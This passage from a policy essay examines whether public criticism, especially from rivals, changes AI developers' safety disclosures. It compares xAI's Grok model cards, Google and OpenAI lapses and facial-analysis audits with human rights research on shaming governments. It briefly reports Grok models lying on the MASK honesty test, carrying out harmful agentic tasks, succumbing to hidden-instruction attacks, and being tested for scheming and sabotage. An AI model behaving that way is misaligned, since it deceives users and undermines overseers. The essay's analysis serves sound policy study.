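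Press coverage can't easily be separated from the rivals' criticism, because Nolan quoted Marks, and Al-Sibai quoted both Marks and Barak. Marks's and Barak's expertise helped make the missing PDF newsworthy. The Future of Life Institute added to the pressure on 17 July, when it advised xAI to publish its evaluations in future model cards and strengthen its draft framework. xAI did both within five weeks.

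xAI's earlier conduct offers a rough comparison. It released Grok 3 in February 2025 without a card and without a comparable outcry from competitors, and never published one. Something had changed by August. The trouble is that too much had changed: the critics had spoken up, but Grok had also praised Hitler and European duties had begun. The most defensible reading is that Barak and Marks contributed to the publication of the card and had little to do with the framework. The EU code was probably the larger influence on both.

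### Whether the change lasted

xAI breached its new framework almost at once. On 28 August, the date given in systems-analysis.ru's *Grok (xAI)*, it released a programming model called Grok Code Fast 1. The model lied on 71.9% of MASK questions, far above the 50% limit that xAI had adopted eight days earlier. xAI's defence was that the limit didn't apply to a model designed for coding, as Gallagher recounts in *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*. The framework contained no such exception in its statement of the limit. Stein-Perlman found the breach, and The Information reported it about a month after the release. An independent watchdog had caught it by reading a company's results against its rules, something any competitor could have done.

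The practice of publishing model cards lasted longer. xAI released the *Grok 4 Fast Model Card* (2025) with the model on 19 September, and this time stated that it had tested the model before release. It did the same for its next main model on 17 November with the *Grok 4.1 Model Card* (2025). One version of Grok 4.1 scored 49% on MASK, just inside the limit.

xAI was less prompt in publishing its system card in 2026. It offered a test version of Grok 4.20 to the public on 17 February, according to *Grok 4.20 pushes xAI's truth-first bet*, and published the *Grok 4.20 System Card* (2026) seven weeks later, on 7 April. The card was in some respects xAI's best so far. xAI reported that outside evaluators had examined an early version of the model for deception and scheming, and described staged scenarios that tested whether the model would sabotage its users or xAI. The measured rate of lying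 fell to 27% on a modified version of MASK.

Grok 4.20 did worse than Grok 4 on other tests. It carried out 30% of the harmful tasks in a test of models that act on a user's behalf, up from 14%. Attackers who hid instructions in the material it was working on succeeded 33% of the time, up from 2%. xAI published both new figures without the old ones, though it included earlier results for other tests, such as honesty. Readers had to find the 2025 model card to see the decline. The test settings may have differed between the two models, and xAI did not discuss the difference in results.

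SpaceX, Musk's rocket company, bought xAI in February, and the AI business was later renamed SpaceXAI. In May, WIRED reported that several safety organisations had written to warn investors about xAI's record before SpaceX listed its shares. The listing went ahead in June. The first new model after it, Grok 4.5, came out on 8 July, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026). Park (2026) criticised its lack of a system card at the time in *SpaceXAI Ships Grok 4.5 at $2/$6*. The company published one on 14 July, almost exactly a year after the Grok 4 dispute.

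SpaceXAI's *Grok 4.5 Model Card* (2026) is three times as long as the Grok 4 card, but most of the first half concerns programming and office work. SpaceXAI describes the card's primary purpose as setting out what the model can do. The card no longer includes the sabotage scenarios or any account of outside testing for deception. The rate of lying is now 0.67%, partly because SpaceXAI stopped counting answers in which the model was obviously playing a role. SpaceXAI now treats this rate as an indicator rather than a test that a model can fail. It calls the model's biology knowledge "sub-threshold" without giving the threshold, although the model scored 65.5% on the virology test, higher than Grok 4.

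The one clear improvement was in how SpaceXAI disclosed corrections. When it corrected errors in its *Grok 4.6 Model Card* (2026) in August 2026, it listed the corrections and their date on the first page. A year earlier, it had deleted the reference to the UK institute without telling anyone.

Publication therefore lasted, while the content on loss of control grew and then shrank. It is doubtful how much of this the 2025 criticism can explain after January 2026, when a California law on AI transparency took effect. xAI (2025) stated that it complied with that law in the version of its framework dated 30 December 2025, and xAI (2026) issued another version in June 2026 using terms from the EU code. The company had not accepted disclosure in general, since it sued to block a separate California law that required summaries of training data, as Sokhansanj explains in *xAI's Challenge to California's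 AI Training Data Transparency Law (AB2013)* (2026). Displacement, which researchers have found among governments shamed over human rights, also can't be ruled out, because xAI reveals very little about its less visible safety work.

### Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-4.1

In two cases from the spring of 2025, the pressure came from outside the competing developers. In the first, Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro, then its strongest model, on 25 March 2025, labelling it experimental and publishing no model card. A spokesperson told Fortune (2025) on 2 April that a card was "forthcoming", and a week later Fortune reported that it still hadn't appeared, in apparent violation of Google's promises to governments. Google published a short card in mid-April, about three weeks after the release. Outside experts complained that it lacked detail, and Google added more over the next two months.

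Fortune's article may have led Google to publish the card sooner, but Google had already said it would publish one. The critics quoted at the time were mostly policy researchers and other outside experts. In August, four months after the card came out, 60 British parliamentarians signed an open letter accusing Google of breaking its Seoul commitments.

Google's later record is uneven. In February 2026 it updated Deep Think, a mode of Gemini 3. The updated mode scored 84.6% on a difficult reasoning test, compared with 31.1% for Gemini 3 Pro. Under its framework, Google should run new safety evaluations when a model's performance rises materially. Gallagher asked whether Google had published any. A spokesperson answered that the older model's evaluations applied, and later added that Google had run further tests. A week after the update, Google released Gemini 3.1 Pro with its own model card.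 Gallagher infers that Deep Think users had spent that week using an unannounced new model, which is plausible, but Google never confirmed it.

OpenAI released GPT-4.1 to software developers on 14 April 2025 without a system card. A spokesperson told TechCrunch that there would not be one because GPT-4.1 was "not a frontier model". Critics included Steven Adler, who had worked on safety at OpenAI. OpenAI's argument had some basis in the White House promises, which covered only models more powerful than the best existing ones, but it also let OpenAI decide which models counted. On 14 May the company launched a web page of safety test results for its models, including GPT-4.1, but it never published a full system card for the model.

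Google produced a card in three weeks and OpenAI a partial substitute in a month, without a prominent campaign by competitors' staff. xAI, which did face such a campaign, took six weeks. The comparison is somewhat unfair to xAI's critics, because Google and OpenAI had an established practice of publishing cards and xAI had none. It does suggest that how quickly a developer responds depends more on its established habits than on whether its critics work for a rival. When Marks criticised xAI, he acknowledged the other two companies' lapses but evidently saw them as less serious.

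### An audit that named some companies and left out others

None of these cases has a proper comparison group. An earlier dispute about facial analysis, software that infers characteristics such as gender from a photograph, comes closest to having one. *Gender Shades*, a 2018 audit by Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru, tested products from Microsoft, IBM and the Chinese company Megvii, which sold its software as Face++, on 1,270 photographs of members of parliament from three African and three European countries. All three products made far more mistakes with darker-skinned women than with lighter-skinned men.

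Inioluwa Deborah Raji and Buolamwini repeated the test in August 2018 and reported the results in 2019 in *Actionable Auditing*. They retested the three companies named in the first audit and added Amazon and Kairos. The table gives the percentage of photographs for which each product got the person's gender wrong.

| Company | Named in the first audit? | Darker-skinned women, 2017 | Darker-skinned women, 2018 | Everyone, 2018 |
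|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | Yes | 20.8 | 1.5 | 0.5 |
| Megvii | Yes | 34.5 | 4.1 | 1.6 |
| IBM | Yes | 34.7 | 17.0 | 4.4 |
| Amazon | No | not tested | 31.4 | 8.7 |
| Kairos | No | not tested | 22.5 | 6.6 |

All three named companies released new versions within seven months of the first audit. Their error rates for darker-skinned women fell by between 18 and 30 percentage points. Amazon's 2018 error rate for the same group was close to Megvii's and IBM's initial rates.

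This is stronger evidence than anything from the system-card disputes, but it is incomplete. Amazon and Kairos were "not tested" in 2017, as the table shows, so no one can tell whether they had also been improving, perhaps from a worse position. The researchers also did not choose at random which companies to name. Microsoft, IBM and Megvii may have been better placed to fix the problem, or already working on it. Even so, the improvements were large and fast enough that the audit probably mattered.

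The auditors also worked under unusually good conditions. They had a precise measurement that a company could repeat, and they were academics with nothing to sell. Companies could correct much of the fault cheaply with better training data, without giving up any sales. A rival who accuses a developer of weak security has none of these advantages.

Amazon disputed the second audit, arguing that the researchers had used an outdated version of its product and had tested facial analysis rather than the matching of faces to identities. In June 2020, during the protests over the police killing of George Floyd, IBM left the market for general-purpose facial recognition, Amazon suspended police use of its product for a year (and later indefinitely), and Microsoft said it would not sell to American police forces until a federal law governed the technology. The audits had helped make facial recognition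 controversial, but the protests were the more immediate cause of these decisions. In 2022 Microsoft announced that it would withdraw the feature that guessed a person's gender. In their 2020 paper *Saving Face*, Raji, Buolamwini, Gebru and other colleagues warned that companies may improve only on the particular task and groups that an audit measures. xAI's falling MASK scores may likewise reflect improvement only on what that test measures.

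### Whether public grades moved anyone

The Future of Life Institute's AI Safety Index publicly compares AI developers. It has appeared four times, which is enough to look for a trend. The table shows the overall grades of the four companies with the fullest public record.

| Company | December 2024 | July 2025 | December 2025 | July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C | C+ | C+ | C+ |
| OpenAI | D+ | C | C+ | C |
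| Google DeepMind | D+ | C− | C | C |
| xAI | D− | D | D | F |

Three of the four have higher grades than they did at the start, but nearly all of the improvement came in the first year, and OpenAI's grade has since fallen. Small changes mean little because the institute added companies and changed its indicators between editions, and reviewers grade partly by judgement. The D they gave xAI in July 2025 also didn't take Grok 4 into account, because they had finished scoring before its release.

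xAI's record is the most instructive. In the July 2025 edition the Future of Life Institute failed it on risk assessment and made two requests about its published documents, and by late August xAI had gone some way towards meeting both. Yet its overall grade stayed at D that December, and by July 2026 it had dropped from fourth place to seventh, Axios reported, and no longer answered the institute's survey. Publishing documents had evidently not been enough to satisfy reviewers who also looked at governance, safety research and plans for keeping advanced AI under control. If the grades put any pressure on xAI, it was not enough to keep the company from falling.

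Meta rose from sixth place to fourth in the same edition. It had received the same advice as xAI in 2025, to do more risk assessment and publish the results, so it is a better example of a company the index may have influenced. But Meta could have risen because other companies fell, and the new laws that every company faced could also explain any improvement. The most direct evidence of influence is still a claim by Max Tegmark, the institute's own chair, that the survey was affecting companies' internal discussions.

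At the time of the 2025 edition, OpenAI was the only one of the seven companies to have published its full whistleblowing policy, and the institute urged the others to do the same. OpenAI had published it only after journalists revealed that its rules severely restricted what departing staff could say about the company. Unlike most grades, the journalists' reporting gave staff and recruits information they could act on immediately.

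The index has had the least visible effect on what its reviewers worry about most. In July 2025 no company earned better than a D for its plans to keep human-level or more capable AI under control. A year later this was still the industry's weakest category, and four of the leading companies had since loosened their promises to pause. Keeping such a promise would be a far greater sacrifice for a developer than publishing a better system card, and no grade has yet come close to being enough incentive to make it.

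## What human rights research found about shaming governments

There have been too few disputes between AI developers to show how often public criticism works, and its effects are hard to separate from those of press coverage and new laws. The record of public criticism of governments is much longer. For decades campaigners, journalists and other states have condemned governments for torture, killings and rigged elections, and political scientists have studied what those governments did next. Human rights norms, like AI safety norms, have no central enforcer. Schmidt (2025) writes in *International Monitoring and Domestic Accountability* that naming and shaming is typically the only means of enforcing human rights norms.

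Kinzelbach and Lehmann's *Can Shaming Promote Human Rights?* describes governments that respond to criticism by denying involvement, arguing that a norm does not bind them or calling their opponents foreign agents. OpenAI likewise argued that the norm on system cards did not apply to GPT-4.1.

### A test on 145 countries

The first worldwide statistical study, Hafner-Burton's *Sticks and Stones* (2008), covered 145 countries from 1975 to 2000. Its index of criticism counted how many of three sources had criticised a country in a given year: Amnesty International's press releases and reports, articles on human rights in *Newsweek* and *The Economist*, and resolutions by the UN Commission on Human Rights.

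Hafner-Burton studied two kinds of abuse. One was political terror, meaning killing, torture, forced disappearance and political imprisonment. The other was abuse of political rights, such as rigging elections and shutting out opposition parties. She estimated whether criticism in one year was followed by more or less abuse later, allowing for the country's earlier record, wealth, population, wars, treaties and form of government.

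The table shows the estimated change in the abuse score for each additional source that criticised a country. A minus sign means less abuse.

| When | Political terror (0 to 8) | Abuses of political rights (0 to 6) |
|---|---|---|
| One year later | +0.055, could easily be chance | −0.019, could easily be chance |
| One year later, adjusted for how critics choose targets | +0.166, could easily be chance | −0.123, borderline |
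| Five years later | +0.206, unlikely to be chance | −0.071, borderline |

These are small changes. Five years after all three sources had criticised a country, its terror score would be about 0.6 points higher and its score for political abuses 0.2 points lower. When each source was taken alone, only Amnesty's criticism clearly preceded more terror the following year, and the countries it criticised most scored about 0.1 points higher than those it criticised least. Among particular acts of terror, Hafner-Burton found that torture and disappearances rose slightly after widespread criticism.

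Hafner-Burton concluded that governments often improved political rights after criticism but rarely reduced terror. The evidence that political rights improved is weak. The worldwide estimates of that improvement were borderline at best, and when Hafner-Burton compared each of 40 countries with its own record over time, political rights did not clearly improve in any region. The finding on terror is firmer, because no version of the analysis showed a clear decline in terror after criticism.

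Governments that had ratified the relevant UN treaties were no more responsive to criticism than those that had not. Each additional source of criticism preceded a 0.075-point fall in political abuses among countries that had not ratified the treaties, and roughly no change among those that had. This is a reason not to assume that criticism works best on the AI developers that have signed the most commitments.

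### Why terror continued while political rights improved

One explanation is that governments have limited capacity to stop abuses. A president can call an election or sign a law, but may have little control over prison guards, local police or armed groups. Hafner-Burton's example is Olusegun Obasanjo, who became president of Nigeria after years of military rule. He opened investigations into past abuses, dismissed senior officers and began to restructure the police. But within a few months almost 1,000 people had died, mainly in ethnic and local fighting that the new government could not stop.

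Another explanation is that some governments offset their reforms on purpose. Sani Abacha, who had seized power in Nigeria in 1993, faced condemnation from Amnesty, the Western press and the UN. He made a few small political concessions to these critics, including holding local elections, while security forces terrorised citizens to keep them from the polls so that the elections would not threaten his regime.

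The two explanations have different implications for critics. More criticism would have done little to help Obasanjo, who needed a better police force. Critics who praised Abacha's elections without looking at the violence would have rewarded a fraud. Hafner-Burton acknowledges that the statistics cannot distinguish between the two explanations.

Strezhnev, Kelley and Simmons (2020), in *Testing for Negative Spillovers*, doubt that such statistics show deliberate offsetting at all. They re-examined two prominent findings, using data that Hafner-Burton and another researcher had shared, and judged the evidence for offsetting weak in both. An invented example shows their objection. Suppose that after criticism, political rights improve by 0.5 points and terror rises by 0.2. The government may be using terror to cancel out the reform. But the criticism may also have encouraged protesters, whom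 the government would have attacked with or without any reform. The rise in terror combines both effects:

0.2 = d + 0.5r

where d is the terror that criticism provokes directly, and r is the terror that each point of reform adds. If d is 0, r is 0.4, and the government is offsetting its reforms. If d is 0.2, r is 0, and no offsetting has occurred. If d is 0.3, r is −0.2, which means that reform has actually reduced terror. The original figures fit all three cases. Strezhnev and colleagues therefore calculate r for a range of plausible values of d, where earlier researchers had in effect assumed that d was zero.

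Displacement remains a reasonable worry, and Abacha's Nigeria is a convincing case of it. But the evidence that governments generally respond to criticism this way is much weaker than the idea's prominence in the literature suggests.

### When criticism seemed to work

Other researchers found that criticism helped under some conditions. In *Shame on You*, Franklin (2008) analysed 873 protests and other challenges to the authorities in seven Latin American countries between 1981 and 1995. Governments repressed challenges less after being criticised, but only in countries with fairly strong economic ties abroad, and the effect lasted less than six months. Criticism from campaign groups, religious groups and foreign governments worked better than criticism from intergovernmental bodies.

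*Shaming and Blaming* (Murdie and Davis, 2012) tracked criticism of governments by more than 400 human rights organisations. It covered about 130 countries between 1992 and 2004, or roughly 1,300 yearly observations (figures from the researchers' OpenGlobalRights article, *Shaming and blaming*). Criticism alone made no difference to killings, torture and similar abuses. It did help where the country had many human rights groups of its own, or where other states, international organisations or prominent individuals also applied pressure. This outside pressure mattered more than local groups, and could be enough even in a country that had none. Local action can still have its own effect. *Human Rights on the March* (Franklin, 2020) found that abuses fell significantly in Latin American countries after protests focused on human rights.

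Matthew Krain (2012) studied the most extreme cases, genocides and political mass killings under way between 1976 and 2008. Criticism by Amnesty, the Western media and the UN commission tended to precede less severe killing. This doesn't necessarily contradict Hafner-Burton's finding, because the two studies measured different things. A government can kill fewer people in a massacre and still have one of the worst terror scores in the world.

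Hendrix and Wong's *When Is the Pen Truly Mighty?* (2012) found that criticism preceded improvement in autocracies, but no change or deterioration in democracies and mixed regimes. For instance, Amnesty's appeals on behalf of individual victims were associated with better civil liberties in autocracies and worse ones elsewhere. Hendrix and Wong's explanation is that foreign criticism adds little in more open countries, where opposition parties and a fairly free press already expose abuses, but may be news in an autocracy. Hafner-Burton had earlier found no difference between democracies and other countries, so the point is not settled.

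Public accusations may work better once an independent body has confirmed them. *Naming and Shaming in UN Treaty Bodies* (Schoner, 2023) studied the UN Human Rights Committee, a panel of independent experts that rules on complaints from individual victims. Its rulings are not legally binding, but repressive governments reduced the most severe physical abuses immediately after the committee ruled against them, though not for long. Neither the filing of a complaint nor a ruling in the government's favour had this effect. The improvement came mainly in cases where a civil society group had represented the victim and could publicise the result.

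These studies fairly consistently find that criticism tends to need allies who can add pressure of their own. Their findings differ on the role of regime type, how effective UN criticism is, and how long the effects of criticism last. The improvements Franklin and Schoner found were brief, whereas Hafner-Burton still found more terror, and perhaps slightly fewer political abuses, five years after the criticism.

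### How the numbers can mislead

The worst offenders attract the most criticism, and this alone can make criticism look harmful. Suppose a government's abuse score falls from 6 to 5 after widespread condemnation, while its uncriticised neighbour's score stays at 2. A comparison of the two afterwards would still find more abuse in the criticised country. Hafner-Burton adjusted for each country's earlier record, but critics can often tell when abuse is about to get worse. If a government at 4 would have reached 7 during an election, and criticism held it to 6, abuse would still have risen by 2 points after the criticism.

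Researchers can also overestimate the effect of criticism. When critics speak out at the height of a crisis, conditions will usually improve somewhat as the crisis passes, whatever the critics say.

Critics also choose their targets politically. The ten countries that Amnesty criticised most in 2000 included the United States and the United Kingdom, but only three of the eleven countries with the worst possible terror score (China, Russia and Sierra Leone). Amnesty tends to report more on powerful countries. If powerful governments are better at resisting pressure, studies will underestimate the effect criticism could have elsewhere. If critics instead prefer countries where they have allies and expect to win, studies will overestimate it.

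To correct for this, Hafner-Burton used facts that should affect how much criticism a country receives but not how much abuse it commits, such as the size of its armed forces and how often it missed votes at the UN. The correction fails if any of these facts affects abuse directly, and the size of the armed forces plausibly does. Hafner-Burton also warns that the adjusted estimate for terror should be read with particular caution, because these facts predicted criticism too weakly.

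Publicity can also distort the measurements. When campaigners and reporters start investigating a country, they find abuses that nobody had recorded. Suppose killings fall from 10 to 8 after a campaign, but the share that investigators document rises from 40% to 75%. Recorded killings then rise from 4 to 6, and a successful campaign looks like a failure. In one of Hafner-Burton's checks, the terror scores came from Amnesty's annual reports, so the same organisation supplied both the criticism and the evidence of how governments had responded.

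Most of these errors make criticism look less useful than it is. A finding of "no effect" or a small rise in recorded abuse is weaker evidence against criticism than it appears.

### Governments that never offended

Studies of criticised governments also leave out governments that behaved well because they feared criticism. *Get the word out* (2024) argues that this omission explains much of the disappointing evidence. OpenGlobalRights' *Shaming campaigns as a human rights tool* gives the example of the Zapatistas, a small guerrilla group in Mexico. In 1994 the army had them surrounded, but the government negotiated because journalists and campaigners around the world were watching. A study of shaming would miss this case because there was no massacre to condemn.

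Researchers used monitoring as a measure of the threat of criticism. Monitoring here means the information available about a country's human rights and the network of people who produce it. Between 1976 and 2017, monitoring reduced the chance of new abuses by about 30% in many countries. Torture was about 60% less common at very high levels of monitoring than at very low ones. Actual criticism had no measurable effect, perhaps because governments that chose to commit abuses had already accepted that they would be condemned.

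These figures may overstate the effect of monitoring. Governments that plan to torture people try to keep investigators out, so heavy monitoring may partly result from good behaviour. Still, the argument is sound, and it applies equally to AI developers that publish on time to avoid a rival's criticism.

### A lottery at the United Nations

Schmidt avoided the problem of how critics choose targets by studying a UN review. Since 2008, every UN member has regularly faced three and a half hours of questions from other governments about its human rights record. A lottery in 2007 largely determined the order, so countries reviewed in a given year should resemble the others apart from the review itself. The process is also closer to peer criticism than Amnesty's campaigns are, because the critics are governments with their own records to defend.

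The table shows how often governments took three kinds of action between 2008 and 2020.

| Action | Years without a review | Years with a review |
|---|---|---|
| Began prosecuting officials for human rights abuses | 13.5% | 18.2% |
| Granted an amnesty to political opponents | 2.43% | 4.44% |
| Set up a truth commission | 1.55% | 0.21% |

Governments under review freed more opponents and put more officials on trial, and they could report both to their reviewers. In 2013, Israel's delegation told its reviewers that a group of Palestinian prisoners would be freed that night. But governments under review rarely started truth commissions, which investigate past abuses and may find more than a government wants known. At the usual rate, about seven would have begun in review years, but only one did.

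Torture and political killings did not measurably change. Schmidt's explanation resembles Hafner-Burton's argument about capacity: governments often cannot control the officials who commit abuses, and some abuse comes from bad training or overloaded courts, which public criticism cannot fix quickly.

This is the best evidence available on how governments respond to criticism from their peers, but the lottery decided only when a country faced review, so it cannot show what the system as a whole has achieved. The changes did not persist in later years, and some governments may have timed a popular amnesty to coincide with their review. The results for trials and truth commissions also became less certain when Schmidt accounted for 56 countries whose review dates depended partly on their membership of the UN Human Rights Council.

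### What carries over to AI companies

Like heads of government, the leaders of AI developers can order some changes but can only try to achieve others. A chief executive can have a system card published within days. Protecting model weights from a capable thief depends on equipment, software and the habits of hundreds of employees. Some safety problems are harder still. For example, nobody yet knows how to make a model reliably resist manipulation. A developer that publishes its documents after criticism but still has weak safeguards may be unwilling to fix them, like Abacha, or may be trying and unable to, like Obasanjo.

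Murdie and Davis's finding about allies probably applies to AI developers too. A developer's staff play roughly the same role as local human rights groups, since they know the organisation and can press for change from within. Customers, investors and governments can add pressure from outside. If the parallel holds, a rival's critical post will achieve little unless some of these people take it up. Schoner's results suggest that a rival would do better to get an independent tester to confirm the accusation than to repeat it.

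Companies should in some ways be easier to influence than governments, because engineers can move to a competitor and customers can cancel a subscription more easily than most citizens can change countries. But customers must first learn of the problem and care about it. *Human Rights NGO Shaming and the Exports of Abusive States* found that abuses reduced a country's exports only when campaigners publicised them, and only to importers that respected human rights themselves. A military customer that wants fewer restrictions on a model is unlikely to punish its developer for having weak restrictions.

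Governments and AI developers also commit different kinds of offences. Abacha used terror to stay in power, so ending it could have cost him the presidency. AI developers mostly break safety norms through omission or haste, such as by skipping a test, publishing late or launching before a safeguard is ready. They rarely gain from the harm itself, so they usually lack the main motive for the deliberate offsetting that Hafner-Burton described. In a company, displacement is more likely to result from limited staff and time than from an intent to deceive.

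However, critics of an AI developer have fewer victims' stories to draw on. Schoner argues that personal accounts, such as a torture victim's, make UN rulings more powerful. A missed safety test may have no identifiable victim for years, or ever, so critics have to persuade people to care about a risk.

Commercial rivalry is another difference. Amnesty did not compete with the governments it criticised, and a target may respond quite differently to a competitor.

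If developers respond to criticism as governments seem to, it should first improve compliance with norms that outsiders can check and executives can easily meet. The table applies this prediction to five safety norms.

| Norm | Can outsiders check it? | What compliance requires | Likely response to criticism |
|---|---|---|---|
| Publish a system card | Easily | A few weeks' work at most | Quick |
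| Publish a safety framework | Easily | Little, if the wording is loose | Quick, but possibly vague |
| Let outside testers publish what they find | Partly | Accepting unwelcome results | Slow, and could go backwards |
| Protect model weights | Hardly at all | Costly changes across the company | Little |
| Delay a launch | Easily | Giving up revenue and a lead over rivals | Little |

The human rights evidence adds most to a simple comparison of costs when the safety measure is outside testing, because a testing agreement may cost a developer little money and still be unwelcome. Truth commissions became rarer when governments were under scrutiny. A developer facing public criticism may similarly publish more of its own documents while giving outsiders less freedom to report what they find.

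xAI's conduct fits parts of this pattern, and its documents may have been cosmetic compliance, but one company proves little. The facial analysis companies improved more than their paperwork, but their fault was easy to measure and fairly cheap to correct, so they are consistent with the prediction as well. A better test would be a developer that spent heavily on weight security, or gave outside testers more freedom, soon after a rival's complaint and before any law required it. Several such cases would suggest that AI companies respond more deeply to criticism than governments have.

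## Why criticism from a rival can produce defiance

Unlike Amnesty International, governments often compete with the governments they criticise. *The Geopolitics of Shaming* (Terman, 2023) argues that the relationship between critic and target affects both whether the critic speaks and how the target responds. On this account, friends are the most persuasive critics but are reluctant to speak, while rivals criticise readily and often make matters worse. AI developers are rivals, so the theory seriously challenges the idea that they can enforce safety norms on each other.

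### Why rivals criticise freely and persuade badly

A government that condemns a friendly state risks damaging a valuable relationship. In 2018, Saudi Arabia threatened the United States with economic retaliation over criticism of the killing of the journalist Jamal Khashoggi. Many Muslim-majority countries have said nothing about China's treatment of the Uyghurs, and Terman attributes their silence to fear of losing a profitable partnership.

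A country that defies a rival's criticism has no partnership with that rival to lose. In 2014 the US senator Ted Cruz proposed renaming the street outside China's embassy in Washington after Liu Xiaobo, an imprisoned dissident. Some people in China suggested renaming the street outside the American embassy in Beijing "Snowden Street", after the contractor who had leaked American surveillance secrets. Such gestures take little effort and please people at home.

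In Public Seminar, Terman describes three things a critic can gain. The target might change its behaviour. The critic might win credit from its own public for defending a norm, which is the kind of social pressure that Axelrod called a metanorm. Or the critic might damage the target's standing, which is mainly worth doing to a rival. The last two gains don't depend on the target changing its behaviour, so a critic who wants either can continue long after the criticism has failed to change it. That failure may even help the critic, because a target that behaves worse seems to deserve the attack.

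Rivals tend to use harsher and more sensational language than friends do. The target and its citizens understand the rival's motive, so the citizens can dismiss the charge as an attempt to smear their country. A friend's criticism is harder to dismiss because the friend has risked something by making it. The target also has more reason to satisfy a friend, whose goodwill it wants to keep, than a rival, who will probably still be a rival afterwards.

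A rival's criticism goes from useless to harmful when resisting it earns a leader status at home. People resent being told what to do by outsiders, so a leader who refuses looks like the nation's defender and one who gives in looks weak. This status is the reward for defiance, D, in the earlier inequality. In *State shaming often ineffective*, an interview published by CISAC, a security research centre at Stanford, Terman suggested that Vladimir Putin probably gained popularity at home from Western condemnation of Russia's law against "gay propaganda". Terman also suggested that a leader who foresees such a reaction might provoke it deliberately.

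*Backlash*, Terman's (2016) doctoral dissertation, defines defiance as an increase in offending caused by a proud, shameless reaction against the critic. A government that only denies the facts or makes excuses is deflecting. Terman expected defiance to be more likely when the target has weak ties to the critic, when the critic is biased or inaccurate, and when the criticism denigrates the actor instead of the act. By that last condition, Samuel Marks's complaint about Grok 4 was less likely to provoke defiance, because he called the lack of a report reckless.

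The theory implies that shaming is most common where it is least likely to work, which could mislead researchers. Suppose friends criticise governments 10 times and succeed 5 times, while rivals criticise them 100 times and succeed 10 times. Governments then comply after 15 of 110 criticisms, or about 14%. A study that ignored who was speaking would suggest that criticism rarely works, although criticism from friends worked half the time. This could explain some of the weak average effects in the human rights research.

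### Uganda, Iran and Nigeria

Terman's best-known example is a bill against homosexuality that a Ugandan legislator introduced in 2009. Some versions included the death penalty. Western governments condemned the bill, and several donors suspended aid. Despite this combination of criticism and material pressure, Ugandan politicians made the bill a symbol of national sovereignty, and parliament passed it. President Yoweri Museveni, who by most accounts had wanted a compromise, signed it in February 2014. *The Geopolitics of Shaming* (Keen, 2025), a review of Terman's book, quotes the Ugandan journalist Andrew Mwenda as saying that President Obama's public threat was "the very reason" Museveni went ahead. A Ugandan court annulled the law in August 2014 because too few legislators had been present for the vote.

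The case is strong evidence that foreign criticism can become a political asset, but weaker evidence about criticism from rivals, because Uganda's critics were its donors. By Terman's reasoning, they should have had more influence than most. The bill was also popular in Uganda, and parliament might have passed it without any foreign outcry. The critics did not fail completely, since the law that Museveni signed set a maximum penalty of life imprisonment instead of death.

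A better explanation for Uganda may be that the two sides did not share the norm. Terman told CISAC that shaming will fail if the target does not accept that the conduct is wrong. Disagreement about norms is hard to separate from rivalry among governments, because friendly governments tend to agree about more norms than hostile ones.

Iran's response to a campaign against stoning fits the theory more closely. An Iranian court had sentenced Sakineh Mohammadi Ashtiani to death by stoning for adultery, and in 2010 her case drew worldwide protest. Iranian officials accused Western states of spreading propaganda and pointed out that the United States also executes people. Drawing on interviews and archives, Terman concludes that the campaign led them to defend stoning as essential to Iran's religious authenticity and political independence. However, Iran never carried out the sentence, and Ashtiani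 left prison in 2014. The campaign may have both saved her and made officials more attached to the law. An AI developer might similarly publish a document its rivals demanded while insisting more firmly than before that it had no obligation to publish any.

Outside criticism can also harm insiders who agree with it. In 2002 foreign campaigners protested against a Nigerian court's decision to have Amina Lawal stoned for adultery. According to Aloisi's (2024) review of *The Geopolitics of Shaming*, they got facts about the case wrong and relied on stereotypes of Muslims and Nigerians. Nigerian women's rights activists were then accused of helping foreigners spread falsehoods. The activists asked the campaigners to stop, reporting that some officials had become more determined to carry out the sentence after receiving protest letters with Western stamps. Safety researchers at a criticised AI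 developer could face a similar problem. If they repeat a competitor's charge, colleagues may suspect their loyalty, even if they had been making the same point for months.

Terman's main example of criticism from a friend is American pressure on Saudi Arabia after Khashoggi's death. According to Aloisi, Terman thinks this pressure led the Saudi government to release some political dissidents, and would have achieved more if the Biden administration had kept it up. The second claim is plausible, but nobody can check it.

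### Friends and rivals at the United Nations

Case studies cannot show whether a pattern is general, so Terman and another political scientist, Erik Voeten, used the same UN reviews that Schmidt studied. Reviewing governments make recommendations, and the government under review has to declare which ones it accepts. Terman and Voeten analysed 41,066 recommendations, covering 192 countries in the first round of reviews and 112 in the second. They measured how friendly two governments were by comparing the two governments' votes in the UN General Assembly, and they also looked at alliances, arms sales and aid.

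Governments were less likely to accept recommendations that demanded more of them. They accepted 96% of the mildest, which offered praise or asked for very little, and 84% of those in the middle, which used words such as "encourage". They accepted only 56% of those that demanded a specific change in behaviour.

Friendly governments generally asked for less. When two countries' voting records were closer by one standard deviation (a measure of typical difference), the average recommendation was 0.13 points milder on a three-point scale. In the 2008 review of Tunisia, then a dictatorship, more than 50 of the 64 governments that spoke used their time to congratulate it. But military allies still made 1,454 recommendations of the most demanding kind.

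Governments were also more likely to accept recommendations from friendly countries. When the reviewer's voting record was one standard deviation closer to the government's own, the government was about 6 percentage points more likely to accept a recommendation, and 8 points more likely to accept the most demanding ones. These estimates control for the subject of the recommendation, how demanding it was and the fixed characteristics of both countries. Governments were also more receptive to countries that sold them arms. The results for military alliances and aid were less consistent.

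The gap is real but fairly small. If a typical reviewer has 56% of its toughest demands accepted, a reviewer one standard deviation friendlier would have roughly 64% accepted, and one a standard deviation less friendly would have 48%. This supports the theory's claim that targets discount what rivals tell them. It does not show defiance, because a government that rejects a recommendation hasn't necessarily behaved any worse.

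Governments don't always carry out the recommendations they accept, either. UPR Info, the organisation that compiled the data, found that two and a half years after a review, governments had at least partly carried out 48% of the recommendations they accepted, against 19% of the others. Governments may accept what they already intend to do. Friends may also know what a government is ready to concede and ask for that. Terman and Voeten's scale would not detect this, because it records the kind of action requested, not how painful it would be for a particular government.

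### Whether criticism makes citizens rally

The theory's claim about status depends on how ordinary people react. Terman stresses what leaders gain by resisting criticism. Jack Snyder, a political scientist at Columbia University, gave a psychological explanation in 2020 of why their followers want them to resist. In his account, people take part of their self-respect from the groups they belong to. When outsiders condemn what a group does, its members tend to hear contempt and fear for the group's independence, and they become angry more readily than ashamed. Established leaders can use that anger to recruit supporters. If those supporters build movements and institutions around their resistance, it can outlast the dispute that provoked it.

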